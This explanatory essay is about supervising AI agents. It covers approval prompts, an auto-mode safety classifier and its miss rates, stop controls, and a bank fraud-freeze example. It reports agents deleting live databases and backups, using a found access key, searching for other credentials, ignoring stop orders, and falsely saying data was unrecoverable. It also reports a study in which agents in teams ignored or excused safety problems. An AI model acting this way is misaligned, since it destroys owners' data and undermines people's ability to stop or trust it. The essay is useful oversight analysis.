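| The agent may do this alone | An employee must approve this | The agent must stop freezing payments if |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a payment for up to four hours | Releasing a frozen payment | It has frozen 50 payments in an hour |
| Message the customer | Cancelling a payment | Nobody has reviewed a case for an hour |
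| Add the case to the fraud team's list | Sending a payment | The account records are missing |

At 4:50 p.m. on a Friday, a customer tries to send £18,000 to an account they have never paid. An AI agent freezes the payment, messages the customer and alerts the fraud team. An employee calls the customer at 5:20.

If the alarm is correct, the customer explains that someone claiming to be from the bank's security department rang and told them to move their savings, and the employee cancels the payment. Without the freeze, the money could have reached the criminals within seconds, and they would probably have moved it on by 5:20.

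If the alarm is false, the money might be a deposit on a flat and the new account might belong to a solicitor. The employee then releases the payment, and it arrives half an hour late. The delay is usually only a nuisance, but a seller who set a five o'clock deadline might sell to somebody else.

At 4:50 the agent can't tell these cases apart, and a freeze is a reasonable response to both. Cancelling would also stop the fraud, but it would make the honest buyer start again. The agent can't release payments either, because a customer who trusts the caller will confirm whatever the caller tells them to. The extra half-hour helps only if the employee asks the customer a question the caller hasn't prepared them for, rather than just reading the agent's summary and clicking a button.

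The rules don't specify what the bank should do if nobody reviews the case within four hours. It must then release the payment or keep holding it, and either choice could be a mistake.

### Permission to run a command

Most published evidence about agents comes from programming. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these requests, and many eventually stop paying close attention.

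Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic checks. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits. Other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to a classifier, a second model that checks whether the user authorized them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

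The classifier makes a quick check first, then a slower check of anything the quick one flags. The quick check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduces this to 0.4%. But the slower check lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two checks together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the two together could be from about 9% to 30%.

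In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not clearly authorized it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than no checks, but arguably worse than a person who carefully reviews every request.

### Do people use the attention they save?

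Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

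Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work but watch it and step in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes instead that these users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

The figures fit both views. A new user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, but a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop it. So interruptions would rise with experience even if people paid no more attention than before. Turns without approvals may also last longer, giving users more chances to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions may have started out more confident than those who gave up after ten.

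In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to add technical information or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons don't suggest that people are mainly guarding against disaster. The agent also stops by itself to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it, although Anthropic warns that it may not ask at the right moments.

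People seem to supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. With agents that Anthropic's customers build themselves, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Somebody who uses Claude Code for 20 hours a week, the average Anthropic later reported, can't study every request.

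Fewer requests could give people more time to think about each one. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 100 requests uses 500 seconds. If software handles 95 of them, that person could spend 100 seconds on each of the remaining five, or could still spend five seconds on each and use the saved time for something else. Anthropic's figures don't show which happens, because they don't include how long people look at a request or how often they catch a bad one.

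Companies could test whether removing trivial requests improves supervision by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request and recording whether anyone refuses it. Airports do something similar when they show baggage screeners X-ray images of fake weapons. The time saved is not evidence of better supervision, but until somebody publishes such a test, it seems reasonable to expect some benefit, because approving 93% of requests gets people used to clicking "yes".

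### Nine seconds

A user who is watching an agent may still be too late to stop it. In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup, and says the agent deleted the backups too. Smith writes that the agent reached the database with an access key it had found in the code it was reading.

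Other agents have done similar damage:

- In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin managed to restore it.
- In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").
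- In September 2026 Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at a rate of more than 460 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.
- In October 2026 an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

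Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't show how many agents worked properly. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 of nearly a million actions.

None of these deletions was urgent. Nobody needed the PocketOS database deleted within nine seconds, so a delay would have done almost no harm. A hosting company can hide deleted data for a week before erasing it, so that the owner can still restore it. This is the same idea as Winnefeld's delayed order to retaliate, but it is much safer here because, if the system erased data only after a second confirmation, a lost message would leave the data in place.

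Lemkin's case also shows that telling an agent not to touch a database works only if the agent obeys. An agent with a password that only lets it read the database can't delete anything, even if it misunderstands its instructions. Replit responded to the incident by separating test databases from live ones.

### When each agent leaves safety to another

A company might try to prevent such mistakes by having several agents share the work and check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of Claude models behave as safely as a single agent.

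In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

These goals conflict. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445, which is over the budget. A program that stayed within it could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

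In one setup, a single agent did the whole job; in the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

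The pattern changed in a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't judge a team by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Some agents noticed the problem but ignored it, made excuses for it or treated it as another agent's job. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

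Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task, but it didn't help reliably in both tasks. Requiring the programmers to report concerns to the manager didn't solve the problem either.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level of safety. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. When teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, a similar arrangement with an ethics lead instead worked best.

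This remedy is in tension with the case for narrow permissions. The agents that deleted databases did more than their owners wanted, while the programmers in the sepsis task did too little because they kept to their assigned parts. A safety lead with permission to change any file could damage one by mistake. A more cautious company might instead let the lead pause the work and call a person, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this. They also tested only Claude models, in tasks without an emergency.

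The bank could have the same problem if one agent froze payments, another messaged customers and a third organized the fraud team's list. If the list stopped updating, each agent might do its own job correctly while hundreds of customers waited. The bank needs to assign one agent or employee to check that somebody has seen each case.

### Who can stop an agent?

Microsoft AI's September 2026 draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company wants the code to guide how it develops its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

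Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials. The rule about failing in Microsoft's code would require the agent to report that it couldn't finish. If Smith's account is right, the same rule would have saved the PocketOS database, provided the model followed it.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October for an emergency brake that would let authorized staff halt a model even partway through a job, without relying on the model's cooperation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nadella compares models to employees with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, so the limits on what a model can do should be outside the model. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider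 risk*, makes a similar comparison with a bank, which doesn't automatically let a brilliant analyst sign for its money.

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting messages from an email inbox even though Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told it to ask before acting. It ignored the orders to stop that Yue sent from a phone, so Yue had to run to the computer where it was working. A stop button that only sends the agent a message is much weaker than one that cuts off its access.

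Even a good stop control works only if someone is close enough to use it. It could save most of an inbox or limit a run of mistaken freezes, but nobody could have used it in time to save a database that disappeared in nine seconds.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent whenever something looks wrong would also make it unreliable for long jobs. Suppose Anthropic's classifier has to check 250 harmless actions during a job. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it blocks at least one. If every block ended the job, most such jobs would fail.

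When a classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually continues and looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present. The agent can therefore recover from a single false alarm with one more attempt, but eventually has to stop if it keeps trying to do something dangerous.

In other cases the pause is dangerous. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stationary taxis added to the traffic jams. Waiting for a person is sensible when one taxi needs confirmation, but it works badly when a whole fleet needs it for the same reason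 and there are only enough employees for an ordinary day.

Anthropic's data on AI agents includes cases where they responded to fires or moved containers of sodium, a metal that reacts violently with water. Some may have been simulations, but they show why the right way to stop depends on the task.

| Task | If the agent stops halfway | Safer default |
|---|---|---|
| Sending 1,000 emails | The remaining emails stay unsent | Stop at once |
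| Moving money between two accounts | The money may leave one account without reaching the other | Complete or reverse the transfer, then stop |
| Carrying a container of sodium | The container may end up somewhere unsafe | Put it down in a safe place, then stop |
| Controlling ventilation during a fire | Smoke may spread | Hand control to a simpler system or a person |

Letting an agent decide when it is safe to stop would weaken people's ability to stop it. An agent that has misunderstood its task may mistakenly report that stopping would be dangerous, and an attacker who controls an agent could make it report the same thing. The owner can avoid this by building a safe way to stop into the equipment. Databases have long grouped related changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent moving a customer's money can then stop at any moment without losing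 it. Similarly, a robot arm can have a separate controller that lowers whatever the arm is holding when the agent stops.

Microsoft's rule about failing a task also works better if the agent fails early. If an agent is halfway through moving a database when it discovers that it lacks permission for the next step, it may leave the data in two places. The agent should check that it has all the permissions it needs before it changes anything.

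OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Relying on that judgment is reasonable for choosing how to do a task, but riskier for deciding to continue after somebody has pressed stop.

The bank can choose what happens by default when the four-hour limit expires by comparing the average costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose 30% of the payments that the agent freezes are fraudulent. Releasing the £18,000 without a review would lose £5,400 on average. If holding it until Monday costs an honest customer £200, the average cost is 70% of that, or £140, so the bank should keep holding it. But if the customer is buying a flat and would lose £10,000 by missing a deadline, the average cost of holding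 the payment rises to £7,000, and the bank should release it.

A criminal who learned of this exception would tell victims to describe every payment as a house purchase. The bank might do better to staff its phone line on Friday evenings.
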